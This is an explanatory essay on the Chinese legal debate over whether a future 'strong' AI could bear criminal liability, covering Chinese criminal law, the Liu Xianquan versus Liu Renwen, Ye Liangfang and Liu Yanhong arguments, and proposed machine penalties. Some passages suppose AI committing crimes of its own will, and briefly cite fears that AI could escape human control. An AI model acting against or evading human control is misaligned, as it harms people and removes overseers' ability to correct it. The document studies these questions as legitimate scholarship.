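# The Chinese legal debate on criminal liability for artificial intelligence

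## How Chinese criminal law decides who can commit a crime

Since about 2017, criminal-law scholars in China have disagreed about whether an artificial intelligence (AI) could itself commit a crime and be punished for it. The dispute concerns future systems that would act on a will of their own, and neither side wants to prosecute today's software. The arguments rest on ordinary criminal law: whom a court can convict, what state of mind a conviction requires, which penalties exist, and how the legislature previously extended criminal liability to organisations.

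In 2015 a robot at a Volkswagen plant in Germany gripped a technician and pressed him against a metal plate, killing him. Liu Renwen's *知的エージェントをめぐる刑事上のリスク及びその責任帰属* ("Criminal Risks of Intelligent Agents and the Attribution of Responsibility") lists this death among accidents caused by program faults. In a hypothetical version of this case, the maker met every safety standard, the operator followed every instruction, and neither of them intended the fatal movement or could have foreseen it. A Chinese prosecutor would first have to ask who could be a defendant at all.

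### Persons and units

In Chinese law, a criminally responsible subject (刑事责任主体) is anyone or anything that a court can convict and punish in its own right. The two kinds are human beings, whom lawyers call natural persons, and units (单位), the legal term for companies, institutions, state organs and other organisations. Judges cannot add a third kind, because the code attaches criminal liability only to persons and units, and Article 3 allows a court to convict only for an act that the law explicitly makes a crime (*Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2020, the National People's Congress's English text). A court therefore cannot convict a factory robot unless the legislature changes the law.

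A human defendant must also have criminal responsibility capacity (刑事责任能力), which is the ability to recognise what one's act is and means, and to control whether one does it. A four-year-old who sets fire to a barn may know that he is holding a match but not understand what fire does to people asleep inside, or why adults forbid it. The legislature set fixed ages for liability rather than requiring a test of each child, most recently in the Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国刑法修正案（十一）* (2020), the eleventh amendment to the code. Under the current Article 17, liability for crimes in general begins at 16. Children between 14 and 16 are liable only for a short list of grave crimes, including intentional killing, rape, robbery and arson. Children between 12 and 14 are liable only for intentional killing or injury that causes death, or that causes severe disability through especially cruel means. The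 circumstances must also be grave, and the Supreme People's Procuratorate, the country's highest prosecution office, must approve the case. A child under 12 bears no criminal liability, even if the child understood the act.

Chinese criminal law assesses people with severe mental illness case by case. A man in a psychotic episode may not recognise what he is doing when he hits his neighbour, because he believes he is fighting off a monster. Another patient may know what she is doing but be unable to stop. Under Article 18, neither is criminally liable if a statutory procedure confirms the condition. The test in the National People's Congress's 2015 translation is whether the patient was "unable to recognize or control his own conduct", but the 2020 translation replaces recognizing the conduct with being able to "appreciate the wrongfulness of" it. This difference matters somewhat for machines,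 because a robot with cameras and a good model of its surroundings might recognise its conduct in a limited sense, but appreciating that the conduct is wrong requires a grasp of norms.

A patient with partial capacity remains liable, though the court may reduce the sentence. If a patient has no capacity, the state can still take protective measures that don't count as punishment, such as ordering relatives to keep watch over the patient or, if necessary, compelling medical treatment.

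Liu Renwen argues that every criminally responsible subject needs capacity, but that capacity alone does not make something a subject. If he is right, proving that a machine can recognise and control its acts would not be enough to make it criminally responsible.

### Intent, negligence and accident

Once the robot is ruled out as a suspect, the prosecutor considers its maker and operator. To convict either of them, Chinese law requires a guilty state of mind as well as a death. Under Article 14, a person acts intentionally if they clearly know that an act will have socially harmful consequences and either hope for them or allow them to happen. An engineer who designs the robot to kill has intent, and so does one who knows that it will kill and ships it anyway.

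Under Article 15, a person is negligent if they should have foreseen the harm but carelessly failed to, or if they foresaw it but were overconfident that it could be avoided. Negligence leads to criminal liability only where the law specifically provides for it. Under Article 16, there is no crime if the harm came from irresistible or unforeseeable causes.

In the factory case as supposed above, therefore, no one has committed an offence even though a man has died. Writers on AI and law call this a responsibility gap, meaning that an AI system has done serious harm for which nobody can fairly blame a human.

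The same gap exists outside AI, since Article 16 would also apply if a steel cable snapped because of a flaw that no inspection could have found. Advocates of machine liability tolerate some such gaps. The best known of them, Liu Xianquan (2021), accepts the gap for today's AI in *人工知能時代における刑事責任の変遷* ("Changes in Criminal Responsibility in the Age of Artificial Intelligence", the Japanese version of a 2019 article). He classes harm that results from the limits of technology and hard-to-foresee causes as a pure accident, for which neither the developer nor the user should be held responsible. His case for machine defendants must therefore rest on the claim that a different kind of machine had chosen to cause a death, and not merely on the fact that the death went unpunished.

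### The penalties

The penalties that the National People's Congress has laid down matter to the debate almost as much as the rules on capacity. Article 33 lists five principal ones:

- non-custodial correction, which means supervision in the community for three months to two years
- short-term custody of one to six months
- fixed-term imprisonment, ordinarily of six months to 15 years
- life imprisonment
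- death

The supplementary penalties in Article 34 are fines, deprivation of political rights and confiscation of property, and a court may also impose them on their own. Political rights include the vote, freedom of speech and assembly, and the right to hold office in a state organ. A court may also order the deportation of foreigners.

Each principal penalty restricts a person's liberty or ends their life. The supplementary penalties take away money, possessions or civic standing, none of which a robot has under present law. Liu Xianquan concedes that no existing penalty suits a machine and proposes that the legislature create new ones. He cites as a precedent the history of unit crime (单位犯罪), which is crime committed by an organisation, for which the law can punish the organisation itself.

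### How organisations became offenders

The 1979 criminal code had no unit crime, so if an enterprise smuggled goods, the courts could punish only the people directly responsible. According to Liu Xianquan, one important reason was that the principal penalties could not apply directly to an organisation. Zhu Yifan (2025), in *中国における法人処罰をめぐる近時の動向 (1)* ("Recent Trends in the Punishment of Legal Persons in China"), divides the legislative history into periods of denial, establishment and development.

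The first changes came in special statutes. The Customs Law of January 1987 and two sets of supplementary provisions of January 1988 allowed courts to fine legal persons (organisations with rights and duties of their own) for smuggling, bribery and some foreign-exchange offences. Zhao Bingzhi (1989) argued in *关于法人不应成为犯罪主体的思考* ("Reflections on Why Legal Persons Should Not Become Subjects of Crime") that this was a mistake. In his view, a legal person was a creation of civil law, with capacities limited to the purposes and line of business for which it existed. He thought scholars should still ask whether the legislature's decision was sound, even though it had already acted.

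Zhao Bingzhi's side lost the debate when the revised code of 1997 included unit crime in its general rules, in Articles 30 and 31. A court fines the unit and, as a rule, also punishes the managers and other staff directly responsible, which is known as double punishment. However, He Bingsong (1998) explained in *单位(法人)犯罪的概念及其理论根据* ("The Concept of Unit Crime and Its Theoretical Basis") that a unit can commit only the crimes that the law expressly applies to units, whereas a natural person can commit any crime in the code.

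Both camps in the AI debate use this history. Liu Xianquan infers from it that the list of penalties cannot determine who is capable of crime, because society first faced harmful acts by organisations and the legislature then reformed punishment to reach them. He adds that a strong AI would resemble a human being more closely than a company does. Ye Liangfang (2019), in *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？* ("Is Artificial Intelligence a Qualified Subject of Criminal Responsibility?"), replies that people make a company's decisions, and that its shareholders bear the fine and have reason to improve how it is run. Liu Renwen similarly argues that a unit's members form and carry out its will. He also notes that civil and economic law had recognised organisations before criminal law did; no Chinese statute has recognised machines in this way.

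The precedent supports Liu Xianquan on a narrow point. The legislature made units criminally liable in 1997 despite a shortage of suitable penalties, so a similar shortage need not prevent it from doing the same for AI. But the precedent cannot show that an offender with no people in it makes sense, because every unit has included people.

Later reform has kept the two kinds of subject. Shen Chunyao (2023) told the legislature in *关于《中华人民共和国刑法修正案（十二）（草案）》的说明* that the draft twelfth amendment mainly concerned bribery and corruption inside private firms. The National People's Congress's amended text of December 2023 still has a section on crimes by units but no equivalent section for AI.

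### What "weak" and "strong" mean here

Liu Xianquan sorts machines into three stages. Ordinary robots, such as a cash machine or a programmed factory arm, carry out fixed instructions. Intelligent robots are capable of deep learning, which trains layered networks of artificial neurons on large amounts of data. He calls intelligent robots weak if they act within the programs and commands of their makers or users and have no will of their own. A strong AI would decide and act under its own consciousness and will, outside its programming. He states that no such machine exists yet.

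Liu Xianquan's distinction between weak and strong AI does not depend on skill. He classifies AlphaGo, which beat world champions at the board game Go, as weak AI, along with self-driving cars and systems that converse with people. He says the same of a medical-imaging system that competed in 2017 with doctors from China's top grade of hospital at identifying rectal cancer, and was slightly more accurate and far faster. A system could outperform every human expert in a hundred fields and still be weak in this sense. Liu also uses percentages to illustrate the progression: a cash machine is 10 to 30 per cent "human", weak AI perhaps 50 to 70 per cent, and strong AI 90 per cent or more. He gives no method for arriving at these numbers, and they add nothing to the definition.

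Ye Liangfang distinguishes weak from strong AI somewhat differently. He defines weak AI as solving problems in particular fields without consciousness or will, and strong AI as able to do everything humans do and aware of itself and its surroundings. Because this distinction ties breadth of ability to consciousness, it is unclear how to classify a system that is competent in nearly every field but has no will. Under Liu Xianquan's definition, such a system is clearly weak AI. Liu's definition is more convenient for the legal question, which concerns whose will an act expresses.

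Unexpected behaviour does not make a system strong AI either. Liu Renwen describes a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on automatic steering hit a truck's trailer because the program mistook the trailer's bright white side for sky. Although nobody wanted or expected this, he treats it as a malfunction of weak AI. "Outside its programming" must then mean more than "unforeseen by its programmers", but neither scholar gives courts a test for deciding whether a system acted on its own will or malfunctioned. This is even harder to decide for systems that learn, because their makers never specify most of what the systems will do.

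The camps agree that weak AI is a tool, not a criminal subject, and that if anyone is responsible for the harm it does, it is a developer or user. Ye Liangfang complains that many opponents of machine liability proved that present systems cannot be guilty, when the other side was writing about future ones. He says the real dispute is over acts that an AI would commit independently, beyond the program its designers gave it.

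### How the debate began

In July 2017 the State Council, China's central government, published its Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan made AI development a national strategy with goals in three steps, and called for laws, ethical norms and the ability to assess and control AI safety. Legal academics responded quickly, and Liu Renwen describes the growth of criminal-law research on AI in the following years as explosive. Ye Liangfang observes that his colleagues, unlike researchers in other disciplines, concentrated on whether AI could be criminally responsible.

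Chinese scholars also cite foreign work on the question. In his book *When Robots Kill* (2013), the Israeli legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy argued that a new type of subject could join individuals and corporations if it met all the relevant requirements of criminal law. Ye Liangfang quotes him in support of the affirmative view that strong AI could be a criminally responsible subject. For the negative view, Ye quotes Sabine Gless and Thomas Weigend, a Swiss and a German scholar, who held that a learning machine may make decisions no one can predict and still have no awareness of its own freedom. Liu Xianquan also cites a 2016 European Parliament draft report that proposed the status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but that proposal concerned compensation for the damage robots cause, not criminal conviction.

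Liu Xianquan, a specialist in economic crime at East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai, became the leading advocate of the view that AI could be criminally liable. In 2019, Liu Yanhong, now of China University of Political Science and Law, criticised the debate as a pseudo-problem (伪问题), a question with an imaginary premise that does not merit legal research. Liu Renwen also opposes holding machines criminally liable, but he regards the dangers of AI as a real problem for criminal law and criticises Liu Yanhong for dismissing it. Ye Liangfang, of Zhejiang University, takes the most sweeping negative position, arguing that no AI will ever qualify for criminal liability because a machine with a human mind is impossible to build.

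## The argument that strong AI could be guilty and punished

Liu Xianquan's central claim is that criminal responsibility follows control. In his 2019 article, he argues that as robots improve, their acts will depend less on human consciousness and will, while their own ability to recognise and control those acts will grow. He treats self-determination and free will as the core of criminal responsibility capacity, so if these pass from the human to the machine, responsibility must pass too. He and Hu Hejia had already reached this conclusion in their 2018 article, *论人工智能时代智能机器人的刑事责任能力* ("On the Criminal Responsibility Capacity of Intelligent Robots in the Age of AI"). In a passage that Ye Liangfang quotes, they argue that a robot should bear criminal responsibility if it develops its own consciousness and will through deep learning and then, outside its programming, commits a seriously harmful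 act that meets the definition of a crime.

### What the "human" share does

The percentages that Liu Xianquan assigns to ordinary robots, weak AI and strong AI roughly measure this transfer. He allows that strong AI could exceed 100 per cent, which makes sense only if "human" loosely means ability.

The idea behind the numbers still has legal consequences, as Liu Xianquan's treatment of cash machines shows. Because a cash machine checks passwords, as bank clerks used to do, he concludes that a person who uses someone else's card deceives the machine as they would have deceived the clerk, and commits fraud. He considers the Xu Ting case of 2006 theft. Xu Ting had about 170 yuan in his account and used his own card and password to withdraw more than 170,000 from a faulty machine. Liu Xianquan argues that this deceived nobody, because the machine had broken down, and that taking its money was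 like taking money from a person with a severe mental illness. Other scholars regard a cash machine as simply a machine.

For Liu Xianquan, a device can stand in for a person as the victim of fraud long before it could be a defendant. But a defendant must be capable of guilt, whereas a fraud victim need only be capable of error. The percentage of human functions a device has does not show when it becomes capable of guilt.

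### Recognition and control

Liu Xianquan believes that a strong AI would be capable of both recognition and control. It would perceive the facts through "electronic eyes" and "electronic ears", and judge the nature and consequences of an act by the ethical, moral and legal norms in its program. Fast processing would give it precise control over its movements, and it could decide whether to act at all. On Liu's account, a care robot that gave a patient a fatal injection would meet both requirements if its camera had read the label, it had predicted the death, its norms classed the act as killing, and it could have left the syringe on the tray.

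The robot's norms come from its program, but its crime has to come from outside the program, which creates a tension. Liu Xianquan partly resolves it by arguing that people are not born with morality either. They acquire it through education, he writes, and the most direct equivalent for a robot is writing norms into its program. An adult whose parents taught him not to steal can still choose to steal.

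Yet Liu Xianquan does not extend this reasoning to Norman, a system that produced morbid descriptions after researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained it in 2018 on pictures and texts about death. He says that Norman has no will of its own because its output depends on its data and program. But people are held responsible even though their character depends on their upbringing, and Liu does not explain what would make a machine responsible despite its dependence on training.

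Liu Renwen challenges the premise on different grounds, arguing that capacity in criminal law requires more than perceiving facts and controlling one's movements. He quotes the scholar Pi Yong, who observes that farm and wild animals can do both without being capable of crime. Human recognition is social, in that people understand what an act means under shared rules and choose how to act with others' expectations in mind. Blame in criminal law serves to uphold norms and to tell everyone else to obey them, so its audience must be able to understand norms.

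Feng Jie (2019), in *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思* ("Jurisprudential Reflections on the Legal Subject Status of AI Agents"), draws the same line between factual and normative cognition. If a keeper hits a chimpanzee for taking another chimpanzee's banana, it learns not to try again, but it doesn't learn that taking the banana was wrong. Human signatures, by contrast, have a normative meaning that someone who saw only the pen strokes would miss. The same strokes can marry two people, transfer a house or vouch for a statement. Feng Jie thinks that robots are like the chimpanzee because they can learn that one act brings permission and another brings a penalty, but they don't understand "ought".

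This is a good objection to the electronic eyes and ears, but a weaker one to strong AI as Liu Xianquan defines it. Feng Jie uses "strong AI" for systems that derive their own rules from data. Liu Xianquan would call most of these weak, so her chimpanzee resembles a machine that he would also acquit. To refute him, she would have to show that no machine could ever treat a norm as a reason for acting. Liu Renwen does not show this either, and at one point relies on the principle that only human beings can ultimately be responsible subjects, which is the point in dispute. Zhen Hang (2024), another opponent of machine liability, argues in *人工智能刑法"主体性"否定* ("The Negation of the 'Subjectivity' of AI in Criminal Law") that criminal-law theory alone cannot answer the question without circular reasoning, so he turns to cognitive science for evidence.

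### Whether a machine could ever have a will

Ye Liangfang calls his own position a thorough negative view, and he defends it separately for cognition, consciousness and emotion.

On cognition, he argued in 2019 that AI succeeds only in single domains. He wrote that AlphaGo and IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won through large amounts of data and computation, like a contestant in a spelling match with a team looking up words behind him. In his view, machines lacked common sense, such as the knowledge that a full paper cup needs a different grip from an empty one. Engineers would have to list the relevant facts for each task, and the number of combinations would soon become unmanageable. He also saw no way, in theory or in practice, for a machine to discover anything new.

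These claims no longer hold for the general-purpose models of 2026. A single model can hold a conversation, translate, write software, interpret images and prove new mathematical theorems, and its makers do not build a separate database for each task. Ye Liangfang's first argument therefore does not establish a permanent limit on AI. This does not show that the models are conscious, since a system could do all of this without any experience or will of its own.

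He argues separately that machines cannot become conscious. He considers three ways of producing consciousness: copying a human brain, building a machine that learns out of something like a child's curiosity, and connecting a brain to a computer. He rejects the first because the brain is too complex and scientists know too little about how consciousness arises. In his view, machine learning is still only calculation, and links between people and machines still run in one direction, from the user's command to the machine's response. Even if scientists came to understand consciousness, he says, they could not transfer it to a machine, because machines are made of silicon and humans of carbon, and because consciousness forms as a person grows up.

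These points give reasons for doubt, but they don't support the claim that machines will never be conscious. If nobody knows how a brain produces consciousness, we can't know that consciousness requires carbon. Ye Liangfang also argues that a machine has no free will if people can switch it off, but a prisoner still has a will even if a guard can shoot him. Ye's evidence shows at most that no one has shown a machine to be conscious, and Liu Xianquan said the same about the machines of 2019.

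### Free will as a legal fiction

Criminal courts convict people without proving that they have free will. Eric Hilgendorf, a German criminal-law scholar, bases his argument on this fact, according to *人工智能时代刑法归责的走向* (2018) ("The Direction of Criminal Attribution in the Age of AI"), an article in the Chinese journal *Oriental Law*. On his account, German law finds a person guilty when five conditions hold, including intent, awareness of wrongdoing and the absence of an excuse, none of which is free will. If a machine met the conditions, the law could extend its concepts of act and guilt to cover it. Hilgendorf answers the objection that the machine would not "really" understand its wrongdoing by saying that it is unclear what "really" means even for humans. He also describes human freedom as a fiction that the state needs.

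Another German scholar, Jan Joerden, disagrees. He argues that guilt and human dignity mean nothing without freedom. In his view, a defendant is a subject before the state, not merely an object of its measures, because the law regards the defendant's act as free, as it does not regard a small child's. He considers a robot's freedom incompatible with human freedom.

The *Oriental Law* article accepts that human free will may be a fiction but denies that the law can simply extend it to robots. It cites the Japanese jurist Saeki Chihiro, who held that even such a fiction must have a basis in social life. People treat one another as free when they make promises, take offence and expect apologies. Nobody yet deals with factory robots in this way. But that could change if people came to live alongside machines that they argued with and trusted, so the argument rules out extending the fiction to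 robots now but not in the future.

Hilgendorf's proposal fits poorly with Liu Xianquan's argument, which requires strong AI to actually have a will, because this is what separates it from a tool. If the law may simply assume free will wherever that is useful, there is much less reason to wait for strong AI. Hilgendorf's proposal may also have been less serious than it looks. The Japanese scholar Nezu placed him on the affirmative side in a 2017 survey, *ロボットの処罰可能性を巡る議論の現状について* ("On the Current State of the Debate over Punishing Robots"). Nezu (2022), in *AI責任肯定論の動向* ("Trends in the Affirmative View of AI Responsibility"), explains that the papers in that survey, from around 2014, were thought experiments. They assumed that AI could not be guilty and showed that there were surprisingly few arguments to prove it.

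### The comparison with units

Liu Xianquan's second argument compares robots to organisations, which Chinese criminal law calls units. In a 2019 reply to his critics, quoted by Liu Renwen, he writes that the greatest difference between a human being and an intelligent robot is that the robot is not alive. He argues that life cannot be a requirement for punishment, because the law punishes units, which are not alive either. He thinks a strong AI is a better candidate than a unit, because a unit exists only through its members, whereas a strong AI would be an individual with its own consciousness.

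Feng Jie answers that a company acts through people. When a director signs a contract within the powers that the company's charter gives her, the intention and the signature are hers, but the law attributes the act to the company. If the company later pays a fine, the money comes out of property that its members hold in common. In both cases the law is dealing with people, and the company is a convenient way of describing their collective rights and duties. No one plays these roles for a strong AI, which by definition acts on its own will. Feng Jie concludes that a robot is closer to an animal than to a company.

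Liu Renwen adds that a smuggling company's profits go into its own account, so the company gains from its crime and punishment can take that gain away. A robot owns nothing, so it cannot keep the proceeds of a crime attributed to it or pay a fine.

The analogy with companies disproves the claim that only living things can be offenders, but it otherwise undermines Liu Xianquan's argument. He thinks a robot is a better candidate than a company because it has no human members, but punishing a company has an effect only because of its human members. His case for the robot must therefore rest on his first premise, that it has a will of its own. The comparison with companies cannot give a robot a will, and would add little if the robot already had one.

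### Penalties for a machine

Liu Xianquan proposes new penalties that depend on whether the strong AI has a body, and a court would choose among them according to the harm done.

| Strong AI | Penalty | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Without a body | Deleting data | Remove the information that the AI needs to commit the crime, much as cutting off a murderer's hands would |
| Without a body | Modifying the program | Limit its learning and access to data, so that it can act only under human control |
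| Without a body | Deleting the program | End its existence, as the death penalty does for a person |
| With a body | Restricting or removing liberty | Limit the space in which it can move while people re-enter ethical and legal norms |
| With a body | Destruction | Eliminate a robot that cannot be reformed |

If the law one day gave robots property, courts could fine them, and if it gave them political rights, courts could take those away. If a strong AI and its developer or user committed a crime together, they would share responsibility under the ordinary rules on joint crime.

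The critics doubt that any of this would be punishment. Ye Liangfang draws on two classic theories of deterrence. The English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham held that pleasure and pain govern human conduct, and the German jurist Paul Johann Anselm von Feuerbach held that the law must threaten would-be offenders with something worse than the frustration of an unsatisfied desire. Fear of prison may stop a thief, but a robot that neither enjoys stealing nor fears deletion has no pleasure or pain to weigh. Engineers are working on machines that recognise and display emotion, but Ye Liangfang does not count displaying fear as feeling it.

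He compares punishing robots to the animal trials of medieval and early modern Europe. In 1522 a church court in Autun, France, tried rats for eating the local barley, and a lawyer defended them successfully. The rats could not connect the trial with eating the barley, and other rats could learn nothing from it.

Pain matters to retribution as well as to deterrence. According to Liu Renwen, Zhou Mingchuan argues that deleting a robot's data causes no suffering and takes away no rights, since the robot has none. In effect, it only restricts the owner's property. If a court ordered the deletion of a hospital's care robot, the hospital would have to replace it. Ren Yanjun and Nie Ran (2024), in *强人工智能刑事责任主体资格的否定* ("The Negation of the Subjective Qualification of Criminal Liability of Strong AI"), likewise conclude that punishing even a real strong AI could hardly serve retribution or prevention.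 Song Jianing and Guo Dawei (2024) take the opposite view in *论强人工智能体的刑事责任主体资格* ("On Qualification of Criminal Responsibility Subject of Strong AI Agent"). They want lawyers to give up a human-centred outlook, and they expect punishment to deter and educate a strong AI, which they believe has some consciousness of its own.

Liu Renwen also raises practical doubts about these punishments. Deleting a robot's memory of a crime would not guarantee that it never offends again. If changing the program would work, the makers should have written it that way at the start. If strong AI could escape human control and even enslave humanity, as its theorists fear, people might not be able to destroy it.

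The *Oriental Law* article argues that if a robot were a person in law, forcibly rewriting its program would resemble a lobotomy, and modern law rejects punishments of that kind. Liu Xianquan's own comparison has the same problem, because China's criminal code does not allow a court to cut off a murderer's hands. By his description, modifying the program also takes away the robot's independent recognition and control, which were his reasons for holding it responsible. The sentence would turn a strong AI into a weak one, leaving no responsible agent to serve it.

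Liu Xianquan's appeal to the history of units answers the objection that the present list of penalties contains nothing suitable. But Ye Liangfang and Zhou Mingchuan object that no penalty could be effective against an offender that feels nothing. The history of units does not address this, because the legislature could punish units with the fine, an existing penalty that people inside the organisation would feel. Liu Xianquan comes closest to meeting the objection when he suggests that robots may one day have human-like feelings and a sense of touch, and that existing human penalties might then apply to them. Without such feelings, deletion could still stop a dangerous robot from acting again, but an engineer could delete it without a trial.

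### ChatGPT and after

The arrival of chatbots led Liu Xianquan to restate his position in *生成式人工智能的发展与刑事责任能力的生成* (2024) ("The Development of Generative AI and the Emergence of Criminal Responsibility Capacity"). He still classes systems such as ChatGPT, which produce text and other content, as weak AI. But he argues that criminal responsibility is not ruled out just because they are not human, have no life or human brain, and cannot undergo the penalties in the present code.

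He then discusses free will, using Immanuel Kant's terms. Human beings are subject to the laws of nature, which determine them from outside, and to moral laws, which they freely give themselves. He suggests that generative AI may also be subject to both, and that one may therefore presume it possibly has free will, which he calls the most essential condition for criminal responsibility.

His suggestion uses "may" twice, so it is weak support for convicting an AI. It also fits badly with his 2019 article, which defines weak AI as having no will. If ChatGPT could already have free will, it would have to be strong AI or the definition would have to change. He may only mean what the technology could become, which would leave the earlier scheme intact.

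He keeps his main position in *人工智能迭代发展对财产犯罪刑事责任的影响* ("The Impact of AI's Iterative Development on Criminal Responsibility for Property Crimes"), from August 2026. He describes the present as a transition between the ages of weak and strong AI, and still counts generative AI as weak. In the age of strong AI, he says, the law should gradually recognise such machines as responsible subjects and as holders of rights. He bases his argument about property on John Locke's theory that labour is the source of ownership. Generative AI can already perform the labour that creates property, he argues, and only its lack of legal standing prevents it from owning the result. If a strong AI could own what it made, a fine would take something from the machine itself, but a court would still not know whether the loss mattered to the machine.

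## The charge that the question is a pseudo-problem

Scholars who argue over recognition, will and penalties all assume that machine guilt deserves study. Liu Yanhong (2019) denies this in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A Critique of the Anti-Intellectual Turn in AI Legal Research"), published in *Oriental Law*. She criticizes legal research on AI in general, including work on copyright and court software, and machine guilt is one of her examples. She suspects that many colleagues took up AI after the State Council's 2017 plan because it was fashionable, and that they will drop it just as quickly.

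### Her three charges

Liu Yanhong first accuses scholars of labelling ordinary automation as AI. An automated machine repeats a set process, she says, whereas an autonomous one makes its own choices. She adds a stricter five-part test from Gabriel Hallevy, who argued that machines could be criminally liable. Under this test, an intelligent entity can communicate, knows that it exists, knows the outside world, pursues goals and is creative. AlphaGo would not count as AI either, because it cannot hold a conversation, so Liu's charge depends heavily on her strict definition.

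She also complains that imaginary problems displace real ones. Scholars, she says, start from predictions that machines will replace human beings, or that algorithms will replace law, and then design remedies. She counts among the imaginary problems some questions that she thinks the law can already answer, such as whether copyright protects what an AI writes. Copyright covers original intellectual creation, and in her view a program that combines words by algorithm creates nothing.

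In 2019 Liu Yanhong was also wary of AI in the courts, because developers could build their own prejudices or commercial interests into an opaque system. She later became more favourable to it. In *Practical Application and Prospects of AI Technology*, written as dean of the School of Criminal Justice at China University of Political Science and Law, she recommends that courts make full use of new AI tools, including affective computing, which deals with human emotion. She treats AI there as a tool for judges and does not return to machine guilt.

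Her remaining charge is that policy proposals have displaced legal doctrine (法教义学), the systematic interpretation of existing law through settled principles. Doctrine keeps legal rules compatible with one another, and she thinks that making a machine a legal person would upset many of those rules at once. If an AI held the copyright in its poems, it would be unclear whether it could sue a developer who published them under the developer's own name, or whether an engineer would need its consent to change its program. If it injured someone, the compensation would come from insurance or a fund that people had paid for. Anyone who wants machines to have legal standing must answer these questions. But company law already has answers to similar questions about who sues for a company and who owns it, so the difficulty does not show that the subject is unfit for research.

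### What "pseudo-problem" can mean

A lawyer might dismiss a question for any of three reasons. It may have a false premise, like asking who inherits a living man's house. It may be premature, like asking who has right of way on Mars. Or existing law may already answer it, as it does the question of whether killing with a new kind of knife is murder.

Ye Liangfang argues that the question rests on a false premise, because he believes that nobody can build a machine with a human mind. Liu Yanhong argues that the question is premature, because even scientists do not know when such a machine will arrive. She does not try to prove that it is impossible. She remarks that the first emperor of Qin and Emperor Wu of Han, however farsighted, would not have bothered to write a law against drunk driving. She finds false premises only in particular examples, such as the Volkswagen robot. Her claim that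 existing law has the answer applies to weak AI, which she thinks poses little challenge to a legal system centred on human beings.

One of her arguments fits none of these categories. She holds that deleting a machine's data could not be punishment, because the machine feels no pain. But this is a reason to answer the question with "no", and a question that has an answer is not a pseudo-problem. On strong AI, her only remaining objection is therefore to the timing of the question.

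Many of her colleagues seem to share the complaint. Maimaiti Wusiman (2024) reports in *ChatGPT等生成式人工智能的刑法规制* ("Criminal Law Regulation of Generative AI such as ChatGPT") that most criminal-law scholars regarded such systems as tools and saw no practical point yet in separate rules for them. Maimaiti Wusiman objects that these systems will inevitably become truly intelligent, but that alone does not establish when a legislature should act.

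### The factory robot and the cash machine

Two opponents of holding AI criminally liable disagree about the 2015 Volkswagen death. Liu Yanhong argues that the robot was ordinary equipment that could not think, and that it killed the technician because something triggered its automatic routine. She sees no essential difference from any other accident at work. If this was an AI case, she writes, then so is a tractor injuring someone in a field. Liu Renwen lists the same death first among the incidents he offers as proof that the risks of AI are real.

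Liu Yanhong and Liu Renwen agree that a program fault caused the accident. Liu Yanhong's reading of it is better, because neither of them points to anything that the robot had learned or chosen. Liu Renwen's other cases are harder for her to dismiss, because they involve cars whose programs interpret the road, which a tractor does not do. The Tesla's program misinterpreted a scene in 2016, and a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

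Liu Yanhong accuses scholars of inferring from the "robot killing" that AI should be legally liable, but it is less clear who made this mistake. The one article she cites for this view, by Li Yuxiao, is about the security of the Internet of Things and appeared in 2014, the year before the technician died. Liu Xianquan's 2019 article does not mention the Volkswagen case. His argument concerns future machines, so the fact that this robot was an ordinary one does not affect it.

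Her criticism is stronger on cash machines. She objects that leading law journals now classify cash machines, mobile banking and the payment service Alipay as AI. China's first cash machine went into service in 1987, and lawyers had already debated, without bringing in AI, whether a machine can be deceived. If the journals were right, she remarks, China would have led the world in AI adoption long ago.

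Liu Xianquan does not quite make this error, because he classes the cash machine as an ordinary robot that cannot learn. Yet he also insists that it is neither a machine nor a human being, because he regards checking passwords as a function of the human brain. A door lock also checks a key against its pins, and nobody attributes a brain function to it. Liu concedes that a cash machine has no emotion, sensation or language, and that any will it expresses is the will of its makers. The dispute over fraud and theft is genuine, but it concerns the card user's guilt, not the machine's.

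### Sophia and the "electronic person"

In October 2017 Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to a robot called Sophia. Some scholars took this as a sign that the law would have to recognise robots as persons. Liu Yanhong calls it a publicity stunt that benefited the state, the manufacturer and the media. She points out that women in the same country could not yet legally drive alone, and cites AI specialists who thought Sophia's abilities were closer to a conjuring trick than to intelligence. She considers the question of legal personality that Sophia raised to be entirely a pseudo-problem. Her typical examples are whether a person who damages Sophia would be liable, and whether taking it apart would be murder. However, she took both examples from a news magazine rather than a law journal.

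Liu Xianquan, however, did cite Sophia's citizenship in a law journal, as a foreign precedent alongside the European Parliament's draft report on "electronic persons". The draft proposed that status only for the long run. Liu concedes that neither Sophia nor the robots in the draft are close to deciding and acting on a will of their own. But he reasons that if lawmakers were willing to treat even these as nearly human, they could properly make a strong AI criminally responsible, since it would be much more like a person.

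His concession undermines the inference. If Sophia has no will, Saudi Arabia must have had some other reason for making it a citizen, and the precedent would not support the case for a machine that did have a will. Liu Yanhong is right about this example. Like her, Liu Renwen regards such grants of personality as attention-seeking, and he cites the same magazine article about Sophia.

Liu Yanhong does not discuss the European proposal, and her complaint about publicity stunts would not refute it, because the proposal addressed a practical problem of compensation. Her point about insurance is more relevant, because an electronic person could pay only with money that people had set aside for it. The proposal still does little to support Liu Xianquan's position, because a criminal conviction depends on blame, whereas a legislature can require a fund to pay for damage whether or not anyone is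 to blame.

### Whether it is safer to prepare

Liu Xianquan rejects the criticism that strong AI is imaginary. He argues that because scientists disagree about whether it will come, jurists should prefer to believe that it will. Preparing for it would be needless but harmless if it never appeared, but if it appeared and nobody had prepared, people would have no time to react. Criminal legislation also takes years, so a legislature that waits for the first strong AI may find that humans can no longer control it.

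He relies on the physicist Stephen Hawking, who warned that AI could bring human civilisation to an end. He discounts reassurances from business leaders such as Robin Li, the head of the technology company Baidu, because they profit if the state leaves AI unregulated. Distrusting interested parties is reasonable, but he also says there is no reason to doubt a famous physicist on a question of technology. Physicists have no special knowledge of whether machines will acquire a will, so his argument depends on the comparison of costs.

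Liu Yanhong attacked this reasoning later in 2019, arguing that scholars who have not yet worked out how to attribute wrongs to individual people are using up academic resources on imaginary offenders, and that dormant articles in the criminal code would be worse than merely symbolic legislation. She is right that Liu Xianquan leaves out these drawbacks of preparing early. Still, even if a few hundred journal articles are wasted, that loss is very small compared with the disaster he has in mind, so her objection is a stronger argument against legislating now than against further scholarship.

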